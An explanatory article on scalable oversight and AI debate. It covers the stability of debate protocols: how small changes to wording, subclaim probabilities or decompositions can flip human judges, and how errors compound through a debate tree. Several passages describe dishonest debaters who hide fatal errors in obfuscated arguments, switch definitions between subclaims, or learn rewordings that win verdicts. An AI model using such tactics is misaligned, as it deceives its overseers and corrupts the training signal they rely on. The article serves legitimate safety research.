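# Stability of scalable oversight protocols under small changes to their inputs

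## Scalable oversight, debate and the human judge

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to give accurate feedback on AI work that people cannot judge directly. It is needed because developers use human judgments to train AI systems. A model attempts a task, a person rates the result or picks the better of two, and training makes the model more likely to produce what the person preferred. If the person cannot tell good work from bad, the model learns to produce whatever looks good. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

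Debate is one of the main proposals for scalable oversight. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human judge's verdict on the exchange becomes the training signal for both. Proponents hope that a person who could never check the whole answer can still settle the small question that decides the argument. This only works if the verdict stays the same when something minor changes, such as the wording of a sentence the judge reads or the confidence someone places in one piece of evidence.

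### Why people cannot judge some work directly

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the debate method, ranks tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. A person cannot perform others but can recognise when they have been done, such as a backflip by an oddly jointed robot. In harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, and a critic who claims to have found a flaw may also be wrong in some subtle way.

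A lot of ordinary professional work falls into this last group. *Cognitive Science*, a list of research priorities from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading code whether it will run. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The project involves dozens of defensible choices, plus rules that nobody thought to write down, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. An expert who reads only the finished paper may have no way of knowing that the agent had broken this rule.

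A flaw can be only a few words long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office in New York but drafted laws containing phrases that gave him enormous power. The legislators who voted for these laws did not notice what the phrases would do. If a language model drafted a statute, knowledgeable lawyers would have to check all of it before trusting it, and repeat this for every training example.

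### From a large claim to one small question

The two debaters are conventionally called Alice and Bob. In an example from Irving and colleagues, they debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The full reason for the right answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one path through it, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If both debaters make the best available move at every turn, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as a single game between two strong Go players is evidence about the opening move.

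The judge in this story is right to change sides after each statement, because each one contains a new and relevant fact. It would be worrying if the judge changed sides without one.

Recursive debate is a stricter form of this exchange. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims that together settle it. Bob picks one he disputes, Alice breaks that one down in turn, and they continue until they reach a question a person can answer. If every claim splits into $q$ subclaims and the process runs for $d$ levels, the judge looks at one of the $q^d$ claims at the bottom of the tree, which is one in a million when $q = 10$ and $d = 6$.

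*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the descent with a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a software project that another programmer normally reviews before they are accepted. Alice has written a large, complicated pull request and claims it is correct. Bob, the reviewer, says that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. Alice traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right. Bob then disputes one step in her trace, a call to a library function, saying that the library does not behave as she claims. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob answers that the production environment runs a different version from the one documented.

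At this point the judge can look up which version production runs. This takes a minute and doesn't require reading or understanding the rest of the pull request. But the reward for the entire pull request now depends on that one answer.

Theorists describe the judge with a deliberately crude model. Human judgement is an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no in a single step:

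$$\mathcal{O}: \{0,1\}^n \to \{0,1\}$$

Here the question is a string of $n$ bits and the answer is one bit. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the benefit of debate with a review of the literature on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The review must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of human judgement, so each study requires a call to the oracle. Asking a person every time would be far too expensive. Instead, Alice writes out all the steps and predicts what a person would say at each one, Bob points to the one prediction he thinks is wrong, and only that question goes to a real judge.

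The oracle can also represent some uncertainty, since a version of the model lets it answer at random with a certain probability for each question. But it cannot represent a judge who is wrong, because whatever $\mathcal{O}$ returns at the bottom of the tree is true by definition. Two wordings of the same question are different strings, and the definition does not require the oracle to give them the same answer. If a real person says yes to one wording and no to the other, both answers count as true in the model, even though the question has only one correct answer.

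### Obfuscated arguments

Recursive debate also has a better-known weakness that does not depend on an unreliable judge. Irving and colleagues had argued that it should be harder to lie than to refute a lie, and their theoretical results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates they ran with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

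The standard illustration uses a very large number $x$ that is the product of two secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that $x$ is composite, so both debaters can be confident that it has factors. But no known method finds those factors in a reasonable time, and the security of RSA encryption relies on this.

Suppose that $x$ is the product of two primes and Alice falsely claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into intervals and claims that each contains no factor of $x$. At most two of these claims are false. Bob knows that at least one is false but not which, so he has to guess. Alice divides the interval he chose into smaller ones, and he has to guess again. By the time the intervals are small enough for the judge to check by hand, Bob has almost certainly chosen one that contains no factor. The judge checks it, finds that Alice's last claim is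 true, and declares her the winner.

If the judge distrusted all arguments of this kind, they would also reject correct ones. Alice may present a long, correct proof while a dishonest Bob insists that it contains an error he cannot locate. The judge hears the same exchange when Alice is dishonest and Bob is honest. Checking individual steps is unlikely to distinguish the two cases, because nearly every step in the dishonest argument is also correct.

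Barnes and Christiano did not think the prime number example would defeat debate by itself, because an honest debater could probably explain to the judge that factoring is hard and that checking the primality proof is easier. They worried more about the physics questions in their experiments, where they saw no comparable sign for the judge to use. In their recipe for an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove anything.

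Barnes and Christiano's conclusion bears directly on stability. If nobody can find an argument's flaw by searching for it, one can trust the argument only when checking it at random would be enough. Random checks are enough if the argument is small, or if it is robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong.

### What stability means, and what happens without it

An argument or a protocol is stable if small changes in its inputs produce only small changes in its output. In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the published papers in the area are correct and support it. If she claims 50 papers out of 99, one bad paper overturns the majority, but if she claims 66, it takes 17. Bob can test the larger majority by sampling a few papers, but to test the bare majority he has to check all 50. Li and colleagues suggest being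 very suspicious of an argument that is this unstable and yet relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step, which seems right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn this idea into a numerical condition, ρ-stability, and build a protocol around it called prover-estimator debate. In this protocol, Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims instead of looking for the false one. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them and she loses. This makes debate less useful but, on their account, not unsafe, because an honest Bob still wins on average against false arguments, stable or not.

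However, this reassurance depends on the oracle, because the theorem assumes a judge whose answers at the bottom of the debate are correct by definition. If a slight change of phrasing can lead a real judge to abandon a correct answer, a false claim can win even when it is not well constructed. Something close to this happened in the experiments that Barnes and Christiano describe, where dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement early on and later adopt whichever meaning suited them.

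In training, a weakness like this is worse than an occasional wrong verdict, because debaters learn from which debates they win. If a harmless-looking edit wins more often, training strengthens the habit of making it, even if no system intends to mislead anyone. Judges' random mistakes would partly cancel out over many debates, but mistakes that a debater has learned to provoke would not, because they all err in the same direction. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that when systems are optimised for human approval, the errors that remain are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers also commonly train a reward model to imitate human ratings, and UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* warns that a reward model trained on flawed judgements can learn to systematically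 approve subtly incorrect work.

Two questions are easily confused here. The first is whether the structure of the argument magnifies small errors. A judge who is perfectly consistent but wrong about a single paper overturns the 50-paper majority but not the 66-paper majority, and this can be calculated without studying the judge. The second, which arithmetic on majorities can't answer, is whether the human verdict itself changes, for example whether the same judge would assess the same paper differently if the summary put its weaknesses first.

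The two can also make each other worse. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of an honest argument about a physics problem, and it already had around thirty steps. At the bottom of the tree, the debaters' widest disagreement was over whether something was about 100% or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. The debaters disagreed outright about the answer but by only a few percentage points at each step, and phrasing alone could plausibly shift a person's confidence by that much.

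### How AISI posed the question

UK AISI's Alignment Team published a research agenda in May 2025 with a short entry headed "Stability analysis". The entry opens with the question "Is stability a problem in practice?" The team proposes to test, with both human and AI subjects, how small deliberate changes affect the outputs of oversight protocols.

The same agenda also lists theoretical problems. The team expects most computations in practice to contain at least one unstable point. For instance, a debater might first elaborate the question a little and then present several independent pieces of evidence, and a mistake in the elaboration would undermine everything after it. The team hopes that accidental mistakes of this sort do less damage than deliberate ones, so that a protocol that rules out the deliberate ones could work with weaker stability. The team asks for someone to make that intuition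 precise. It also asks whether theorems that show how to convert unstable computations into stable ones in other settings have counterparts for natural-language arguments.

On the cognitive science page of its Alignment Project, UK AISI writes that oversight protocols depend on stability, but that "We may not be able to prove the stability of our algorithms." It therefore asks for experiments with human subjects, and lists this among questions on which it knew of no earlier work. The project's reinforcement learning page repeats the entry almost word for word but leaves out the human subjects. On both pages, stability means "that small changes in inputs shouldn't produce drastically different outputs", where "inputs" could be the probability of a subclaim or the text the judge reads.

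## What is changed and what counts as a different outcome

Whether a debate looks stable depends on which input someone changes, what they count as a small change, and which output they measure. For example, reordering a paragraph might lower the judge's confidence without changing the verdict.

### A debate about 99 drug studies

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether most of 99 published studies support a drug's efficacy. The question comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and the number of studies from Li and colleagues. Alice breaks her claim into 99 subclaims, one for each study, that the study is sound and supports the drug's efficacy. She says 66 of them are true. The aggregator, the rule that combines the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the larger claim, is a majority vote, so 50 true subclaims are enough.

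The debate then narrows to study 41, in which 48 of 80 patients improved on the drug. Alice counts this study among her 66, and Bob disputes it. A human judge reads a one-page summary of the study and a paragraph from each debater, answers yes or no, and reports how confident they are.

### The inputs and the size of a change

Almost anything that goes into this debate could have been slightly different.

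| Input | A small change in the drug debate | How to measure its size |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a subclaim | Bob gives study 41 a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.93 | Largest shift in the probability of any subclaim |
| Human answers | The answers for 2 of the 99 studies change | Share of the answers that change |
| Text the judge reads | The summary says "32 of 80 patients did not improve" instead of "48 of 80 patients improved" | Number of words edited, or readers' opinion on whether the meaning is the same |
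| Debater's random seed | Alice runs again and defends study 41 with a different paragraph | No obvious scale |
| Decomposition | Alice makes one claim about each half of the literature instead of 99 claims about single studies | No obvious scale |
| Judge, instructions or day | The same judge reads the same page on Friday instead of Tuesday | No obvious scale |

For the first two rows, theorists have exact definitions. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the correct answers $z_1, \dots, z_q$ and consider any random set of answers $z'$ such that, for every subclaim $i$,

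$$\mathbb{P}[z'_i \neq z_i] \leq \varepsilon.$$

This limits how often each answer is wrong but not how the errors are related. The studies might fail independently, or many might fail together because they used the same faulty dataset.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, instead measure the fraction of human answers that change. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever that fraction is at most ε, whichever answers change. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use an older definition in which the judge is partly random. They measure the largest shift, over all possible questions, in the probability that the judge says yes. This suits a judge who is slightly harsher on some days than on others.

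The same mistake can have different sizes on these scales. If exactly one of the 99 answers is wrong, Chen and colleagues count this as a change of 1/99, or about 1%. Under the prover-estimator definition, the change is also 1/99 if the mistake is equally likely to be in any answer, but it is 1, the largest possible value, if the mistake is certain to be in the answer about study 41.

Changes are harder to count when one answer determines the next question. If the judge decides early on to exclude trials shorter than six weeks, a dozen studies may drop out and many later questions may change. Chen and colleagues recompute the later questions after each altered answer but count only the alteration itself, so altering the six-week ruling counts as one change, however many questions it replaces.

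Nothing this tidy exists for text. The number of edited words is a poor guide to how much an edit matters. A single character can matter, as with the misplaced commas in laws and contracts, cited in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, that cost governments and companies millions of dollars. Someone could also rewrite the whole summary of study 41 without changing its substance.

One could instead measure the size of a rewording by how far it shifts the judge's probability of saying yes. This number fits into the theory, where a rewording that shifts the probability by 0.05 acts like any other error of that size. But this measure cannot test whether the judge overreacts to small edits, because any edit with a large effect would be large by definition. For that test, someone has to decide which edits are minor before seeing any verdicts.

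A new decomposition has no natural size either, though it can matter more than any of the other changes. Alice chooses how to divide the literature, so she could claim that at least 25 of the first 49 studies support the drug, and that at least 25 of the other 50 do. If both claims are true, she has her majority. But because her argument now needs both, one wrong answer at this level defeats it, even though the literature is the same and her argument would have survived one wrong answer among the original 99.

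The last row of the table covers cases in which the argument doesn't change. The baseline flip rate is how often people give different answers when they judge an identical item twice, for example on different days. The 2023 model includes this variation but treats repeated answers as independent, although a real judge may remember their first answer.

### When a change preserves the meaning

A meaning-preserving perturbation leaves the correct answer and the evidence for it unchanged. Replacing "48 of 80 patients improved" with "32 of 80 patients did not improve" qualifies, provided every patient is in one group or the other. Replacing "a randomised trial" with "a non-randomised trial" changes very little text but does not qualify, because it removes one of the main reasons to trust the study. A judge who changes their verdict after that edit may well be right.

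This distinction is less clear for the truth values of subclaims. If Alice had a bare majority of 50 and study 41 turned out to be fabricated, the final answer should change. If study 41 was sound but the judge misread the summary, the aggregator would receive the same input and the answer would change in the same way, but the change would be a mistake.

Changing the tone of an argument can also change its meaning. UK AISI notes that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. If Alice only writes "certainly" when she is more likely to be right, changing it to "probably" removes some evidence. If she has learned to write "certainly" because it wins debates, the judge learns very little from the word, and changing it comes much closer to preserving the meaning.

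The hardest cases are words that some readers treat as synonyms. Suppose an experimenter asks whether study 41 supports the drug's "efficacy", then changes that word to "effectiveness". Most people would notice no difference, but clinical researchers often use "efficacy" for how well a drug works under the controlled conditions of a trial and "effectiveness" for how well it works in ordinary practice. A tightly controlled trial might support the first but provide little evidence of the second. A judge who answers yes to one version and no to the other may have been careless, or may have understood the question better than the experimenter did. It seems safer to leave such pairs out of any count of unjustified changes, or at least to report them separately.

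A debater could exploit the same ambiguity. In its 2025 sketch of a debate safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy), UK AISI warns that a debater might define one term differently in different subclaims, so that an invalid argument appears valid. Alice could count some studies because they show efficacy and others because they show effectiveness, then claim that a majority show "the drug works". A judge who sees only study 41 could not tell that the definition had changed between studies.

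### Random changes and chosen ones

Who picks the change also matters. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leaves open whether debate could work with a judge who errs on an arbitrary set of questions of limited size, or on a randomly selected set. In the drug debate, 17 wrong answers can overturn a majority of 66 of the 99 studies only if they all fall on Alice's supporting studies. If they fall at random across the 99, some of them turn a no into a yes, and on average about 60 studies still appear to support the drug.

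Wording works similarly. Suppose each rewording of Alice's paragraph has a 5% chance of changing the verdict. If she can predict the judge well enough to test ten rewordings and submit the best, and their effects are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 40%. An experiment that averages over randomly chosen rewordings would measure the 5%. A trained debater could get much closer to the 40%, even using only rewordings that preserve the meaning.

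### Which outcome changes

The simplest outcome is the verdict. A flip occurs when two versions of the same item receive opposite verdicts. Flips are easy to count, but whether a change produces one depends on the judge's initial confidence. A drop in confidence from 51% to 49% flips the verdict, while a much larger drop from 99% to 55% does not.

The formal definitions also differ on what counts as a change in the output. ε-robustness requires that the output does not change until the errors exceed a threshold. ρ-stability allows the chance of a wrong output to grow, but only in proportion to the error. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the larger claim may be wrong with probability at most ρ times ε. A protocol can also have a third outcome besides yes and no. UK AISI describes prover-estimator debate as returning no answer to an unstable question.

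Training depends on the debaters' reward, which can change by much more than the judge's confidence does. In the last round of prover-estimator debate, Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Her reward is the distance between that probability and the judge's answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it is negative if she got the direction wrong. Suppose Bob gives study 41 a probability of 0.9 and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.1 if the judge says yes and loses 0.9 if the judge says no. If the judge's answer changes from yes to no, her reward falls by a full point, even if the judge's confidence moved by only two percentage points. In earlier rounds the reward depends partly on random draws from Bob's probabilities, so it can differ between two debates in which everyone said the same things.

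Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the important quantity is how much more an AI system earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. They call this the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

Here $p_\top$ is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after a system has argued for it, and $p_\bot$ is the probability given to the false answer after a system has argued for it. The two come from different conversations, so they need not add up to 1. In the paper's example they are 0.8 and 0.6, and their natural logarithms differ by about 0.29 in favour of honesty.

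If a more fluent style raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.675, the judge becomes more confident in both conversations, but the difference in log probability is still 0.29. If a change in wording instead helps only the false answer and raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.8, the difference falls to zero and the reward for honesty disappears. A study that counted only flipped verdicts would miss this, because the judge already believed the false answer at 0.6.

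How much this would change a trained system's behaviour depends on how closely the system follows its reward. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues model the probability that a system argues for the truth as

$$\frac{e^{\text{ASD}/\beta}}{1+e^{\text{ASD}/\beta}},$$

where a low β means that even a slight advantage decides the matter. With β at 0.1, the trick of wording would reduce the probability of honest argument from about 95% to 50%. As β approaches zero, any change that moves the difference from just above zero to just below it would turn a system that always argues for the truth into one that never does. This is an assumption about how systems respond to incentives, and real training may be more forgiving. It does show why a small effect on the judge need not remain small.

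### Stability, accuracy and agreement

A protocol can be stable without providing any oversight. A judge who says yes to everything is a simple example. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a less obvious one, OpenTrust, to criticise accuracy as a measure. In OpenTrust, an AI system chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. When they tried this choice on a sample of grade-school maths problems, the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer over 90% of the time. The judge's verdicts would therefore be mostly right, and rewording the arguments could not change them. But this accuracy depends on the model being honest. The judge would have believed a false answer just as readily, so the agent score difference is zero.

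Agreement between judges is also different from stability. Two judges might each be consistent and still disagree about study 41 every time they see it. A hundred judges might agree with one another about each version of the summary, yet all reverse their verdicts when its paragraphs are swapped. Some protocols are even designed for judges who disagree. In an example from the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debater predicts with probability 3/4 that a person would say a study has a clear flaw, and wins the dispute if the share of raters who say so is close enough to 3/4. That outcome can be stable even though the raters never agree.

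A low flip rate is hard to interpret unless the test also includes items in which the evidence changes. If a judge calls a study sound under both wordings of its summary, and still does so after learning that the investigators made up the data, the judge's verdict depends on neither the wording nor the evidence.

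## How errors in subclaims reach the final answer

In the drug debate, how much a mistake about one study affects the final answer depends on the aggregator and on how many studies really support the drug.

### The aggregator and ρ-stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write the aggregator as a function

$$M_D(x, y, z) \in \{0,1\}.$$

Here $x$ is the claim in dispute, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_q)$ is the list of subclaims, and $z = (z_1, \dots, z_q)$ is the list of answers to them, with 1 for true and 0 for false. In the drug debate, $M_D$ returns 1 if at least 50 of the 99 answers are 1.

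All parties agree on the rule $M_D$ before the debate starts. $M_D$ takes both the subclaims and their answers as input, so the same rule can require every step of a proof to be right but only a majority of studies. Li and colleagues also allow $M_D$ to reject a decomposition, for instance when a person could not easily verify that the subclaims settle the claim. If $M_D$ accepts the decomposition, correct answers to the subclaims must produce the correct answer to the claim, so a wrong final answer always comes from at least one wrong answer to a subclaim.

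Now let $z$ be the correct answers and $z'$ the answers that the aggregator actually receives, which are random because whoever supplies them sometimes makes mistakes. The aggregator is ρ-stable at $(x, y)$ if, for every $\varepsilon$ and every random $z'$ with $\mathbb{P}[z'_i \neq z_i] \leq \varepsilon$ for each $i$,

$$\mathbb{P}\big[M_D(x,y,z') \neq M_D(x,y,z)\big] \leq \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

$\varepsilon$ is the error rate of the subclaims, and $\rho$ is the largest factor by which the aggregator can multiply that rate. If $\rho$ is 4 and each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the larger claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

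The mistakes may depend on one another in any way. Suppose 66 of the 99 studies support the drug, and on 1% of occasions a misunderstanding makes the judge misread all 66. The final answer is then wrong 1% of the time. But only 17 mistakes are needed to overturn the majority, so the final answer can be wrong more often at the same error rate per study. Suppose the judge instead misreads a random 17 of the supporting studies on about 3.9% of occasions. Each supporting study is still misread on only about 1% of occasions, since 3.9% × 17/66 is about 1%, but the final answer is wrong 3.9% of the time. No other arrangement makes it wrong more often, so $\rho$ is about 3.9.

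### The 2026 correction

The 2025 preprint by Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a different definition. It limited the chance that answer $i$ is wrong given the answers before it, and required the same limit to hold for every possible sequence of earlier answers.

If each study has at most a 1% chance of being misread whatever happened with the others, the chance of 17 or more mistakes among the 66 is less than one in a trillion. The judge with the occasional misunderstanding doesn't satisfy this condition, because once they have misread one supporting study they are certain to misread the next. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, calls this a shared blind spot. The correlation leaves the error rate for each piece of evidence unchanged, so spot checks on single items would not reveal the problem.

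The conditional definition left an error in the paper's main theorem. In prover-estimator debate, Alice sees Bob's probabilities only for the sequence of answers the protocol draws. Bob could put his large errors in sequences that almost never come up. Alice would then usually find only small errors to dispute, even if Bob's estimate for the whole claim was much further from the truth.

The July 2026 version instead uses marginal probabilities, meaning the overall chance that each answer is wrong, whatever happens to the others. This makes the condition on arguments harder to meet. The 2025 theorem assumed $\rho = 1/2$, so errors at least halved with every step up the tree. Under the new definition, $\rho$ cannot be less than 1 for any aggregator whose answer can change, so at best errors pass upwards without growing. This is because mistakes can happen together. If a set of mistakes that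 changes the answer occurs with probability $\varepsilon$, and no mistakes occur otherwise, then each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ and the final answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Finding $\rho$ from the definition would mean searching every possible pattern of dependent mistakes. But researchers who study Boolean functions (functions from strings of bits to a single bit) had already defined a quantity that equals $\rho$.

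Write $f(z)$ for the aggregator with the claim and subclaims held fixed. A sensitive block is a set $B$ of subclaims such that changing all the answers in $B$, and no others, changes the value of $f$. In the drug debate, any 17 of the 66 supporting studies form a sensitive block. Now give each sensitive block a weight $w_B$, and make the total weight as large as possible without letting any single subclaim carry more than 1:

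$$\text{fbs}_z(f) = \max \sum_{B} w_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_B \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \leq 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear, and its optimal value is the fractional block sensitivity of $f$ at $z$.

Let $e_B$ be the probability that $B$ is exactly the set of wrong answers. The final answer is wrong when $B$ is sensitive, so its total error probability is the sum of $e_B$ over the sensitive blocks. Subclaim $i$ is wrong whenever $B$ contains $i$, so the sum of $e_B$ over the blocks containing $i$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Setting $w_B = e_B/\varepsilon$ gives the linear program above, so the error can grow by at most a factor equal to the program's maximum. Multiplying the best weights by $\varepsilon$ gives a pattern of mistakes that reaches this maximum, as long as $\varepsilon$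 is small enough that the probabilities don't add up to more than 1. Hence the smallest $\rho$ for which the aggregator is ρ-stable equals $\text{fbs}_z(f)$, where $z$ denotes the correct answers.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. This one puts weights on the subclaims instead:

$$\text{fbs}_z(f) = \min \sum_{i} t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_i \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

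*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as packing and hitting. The first maximizes the number of sensitive blocks packed without overloading any subclaim, and its dual minimizes the total weight on subclaims needed to hit every block.

The dual gives a short proof that errors grow by at most a factor of $\rho$. Whenever the final answer is wrong, the wrong subclaims form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1. Each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so the expected total weight of the wrong subclaims is at most $\varepsilon \sum_i t_i$. By Markov's inequality, the final answer is therefore wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon \sum_i t_i$. Debate protocols can also use these weights to decide which subclaims to check.

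Simpler measures miss part of this. Sensitivity, one of the measures in *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018), counts the single answers that would change the outcome if they changed alone. For 66 studies out of 99 there are none, so the sensitivity is 0 and the vote looks perfectly safe. Block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that fit without overlapping. As *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) notes, restricting the weights in the first linear program to 0 or 1 gives this measure. Three groups of 17 fit into 66 studies, with 15 left over, so the block sensitivity is 3. Allowing fractional weights raises this to 3.9, because overlapping blocks can use the remaining 15 studies.

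### Proofs and votes

Suppose first that a claim is true only if all its $q$ subclaims are true, as with the steps of a proof. This aggregator is the logical AND. When every subclaim is true, any one of them is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each of these single-member blocks a weight of 1 makes a total of $q$, and the dual confirms that one cannot do better. So

$$\rho = q.$$

If a 100-step proof always contains exactly one error, at a random step, then each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, even though that one error always makes the proof invalid.

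For a majority vote, let $q$ be odd and let $m$ of the $q$ subclaims be true, where $m$ is more than half. To overturn the result, at least

$$k = m - \frac{q-1}{2}$$

of the true subclaims have to come out false. Put a weight of $1/k$ on each true subclaim. Every sensitive block then has a weight of at least 1, and the total is $m/k$. Spreading weight evenly over all groups of $k$ true subclaims gives the same total in the first program, so this is the exact value:

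$$\rho = \frac{m}{m - (q-1)/2}.$$

| Argument | Fewest mistakes that change the answer | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 studies support the drug | 50 | 1.98 |
| 80 of 99 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 55 of 99 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 51 of 99 | 2 | 25.5 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 |
| Proof with 99 steps, all correct | 1 | 99 |
| Proof with 99 steps, one of them wrong | 1 | 1 |

Li and colleagues give the value for a two-thirds majority as 4, which is what the formula approaches as the number of studies grows.

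The last two rows use the same aggregator. When all 99 steps are correct, a mistake about any of them makes the proof look invalid. When step 41 is wrong, the proof looks valid only if the judge makes a mistake about step 41. If the judge gets that step wrong at most 1% of the time, they also get the conclusion wrong at most 1% of the time. The value of $\rho$ therefore depends on both the aggregator and the set of correct answers. Accepting a long proof takes much more trust in the judge than rejecting one because of a known flaw.

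The same two rows show that the number of mistakes needed to change the answer doesn't determine $\rho$. In this respect $\rho$-stability differs from the $\varepsilon$-robustness of Chen and colleagues, which depends only on the fraction of answers that can change without affecting the result. Li and colleagues observe that $\varepsilon$-robustness implies a limit on fractional block sensitivity, on the order of $1/\varepsilon$, because one can put the same weight on every answer. In the drug debate, equal weights of 1/17 on all 99 studies add up to 5.8, which is higher than 3.9 because a third of the weight goes to studies that already count against the drug. The converse is false, since the proof with one wrong step has the lowest possible $\rho$ and almost no robustness.

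More evidence can increase $\rho$. A single study has a $\rho$ of 1, a unanimous vote of 3 studies has 1.5, and a unanimous vote of 99 has 1.98. The definition allows all the mistakes to coincide, in which case the extra studies offer no protection. Trusting 99 studies more than one, as people usually do, requires the additional assumption that their errors are at least partly independent. A wider margin reduces $\rho$ without that assumption.

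### From the judge's answers to the top of the tree

A recursive debate applies the aggregator at every level, so errors can grow more than once. Suppose each human answer at the bottom is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the aggregator is ρ-stable at every node of the tree. One level up, each claim is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. These claims are the inputs to the next level, where the limit is $\rho \cdot \rho\varepsilon = \rho^2\varepsilon$. After $d$ levels,

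$$\mathbb{P}[\text{top answer wrong}] \leq \rho^d \varepsilon.$$

This argument needs the marginal definition because marginal error rates carry over from one level to the next, however the errors depend on each other. A definition that restricted this dependence might hold at the bottom level and fail at the next. Even if the judge's errors at the bottom were only weakly related, errors higher up could be strongly related, for instance because several claims rest on the judge's view of one dataset.

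With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, the factor is 64. If the judge is wrong on at most 1% of the small questions, the top answer could still be wrong up to 64% of the time, which is too high to be useful. To guarantee that the top answer is wrong at most 5% of the time, the judge would have to be wrong at most once in 1,280 questions. A change of wording that raises the judge's error rate by 0.1 percentage points raises the bound on the final error by 6.4 points.

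This is still far better than a tree of proofs. If every node had 99 subclaims and all of them had to be true, the factor over three levels would be 99³, or 970,299.

The bound is pessimistic for most patterns of mistakes, but in general it can't be improved. Li and colleagues treat the whole tree as one function of the human answers. They prove that if every node has fractional block sensitivity at least $\rho$, and no question appears twice at the bottom, then the whole tree has fractional block sensitivity at least $\rho^d$.

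In the drug debate, an adversary can overturn the top answer with a small fraction of wrong answers from the judge by choosing where they fall. Suppose each of the 99 subclaims rests on 99 smaller ones, each of those rests on 99 questions for the judge, and every true claim has a majority of 66. To overturn the top answer, the adversary must overturn 17 of the 66 true claims below it, 17 of the 66 below each of those, and 17 of the 66 correct answers below each of those. That takes 17³ = 4,913 wrong answers out of 970,299, or about 0.5 per cent. The same number of errors scattered at random would almost certainly not change the top answer.

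The condition that no question appears twice also matters. Li and colleagues give the example of an AND whose $q$ subclaims all lead to the same question. The aggregator alone has a $\rho$ of $q$, but the final answer depends on one human answer, so the error doesn't grow. Multiplying the values of $\rho$ can therefore overstate how much errors grow when several subclaims depend on the same facts.

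Alice's choice of decomposition can also raise the factor unnecessarily. Suppose she splits the literature into two halves and needs 25 supporting studies in each, and 33 in each support the drug. Each half then has a $\rho$ of 33/9, or about 3.7, and the step that combines them has a $\rho$ of 2 because she needs both. Over the two levels, errors can grow by a factor of 7.3, compared with 3.9 if she counts the same 99 studies directly.

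### Which arguments come out stable

Long proofs are sensitive to small errors in their subclaims, and splitting the proofs into smaller pieces doesn't help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a natural way to break down any computation, in which Alice claims that each half of the steps is correct, then splits each half again, and so on. Each split has a $\rho$ of only 2, but these factors multiply across levels. A computation with 1,024 steps needs ten levels, so the total factor is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, the same as if Alice had listed all the steps at once.

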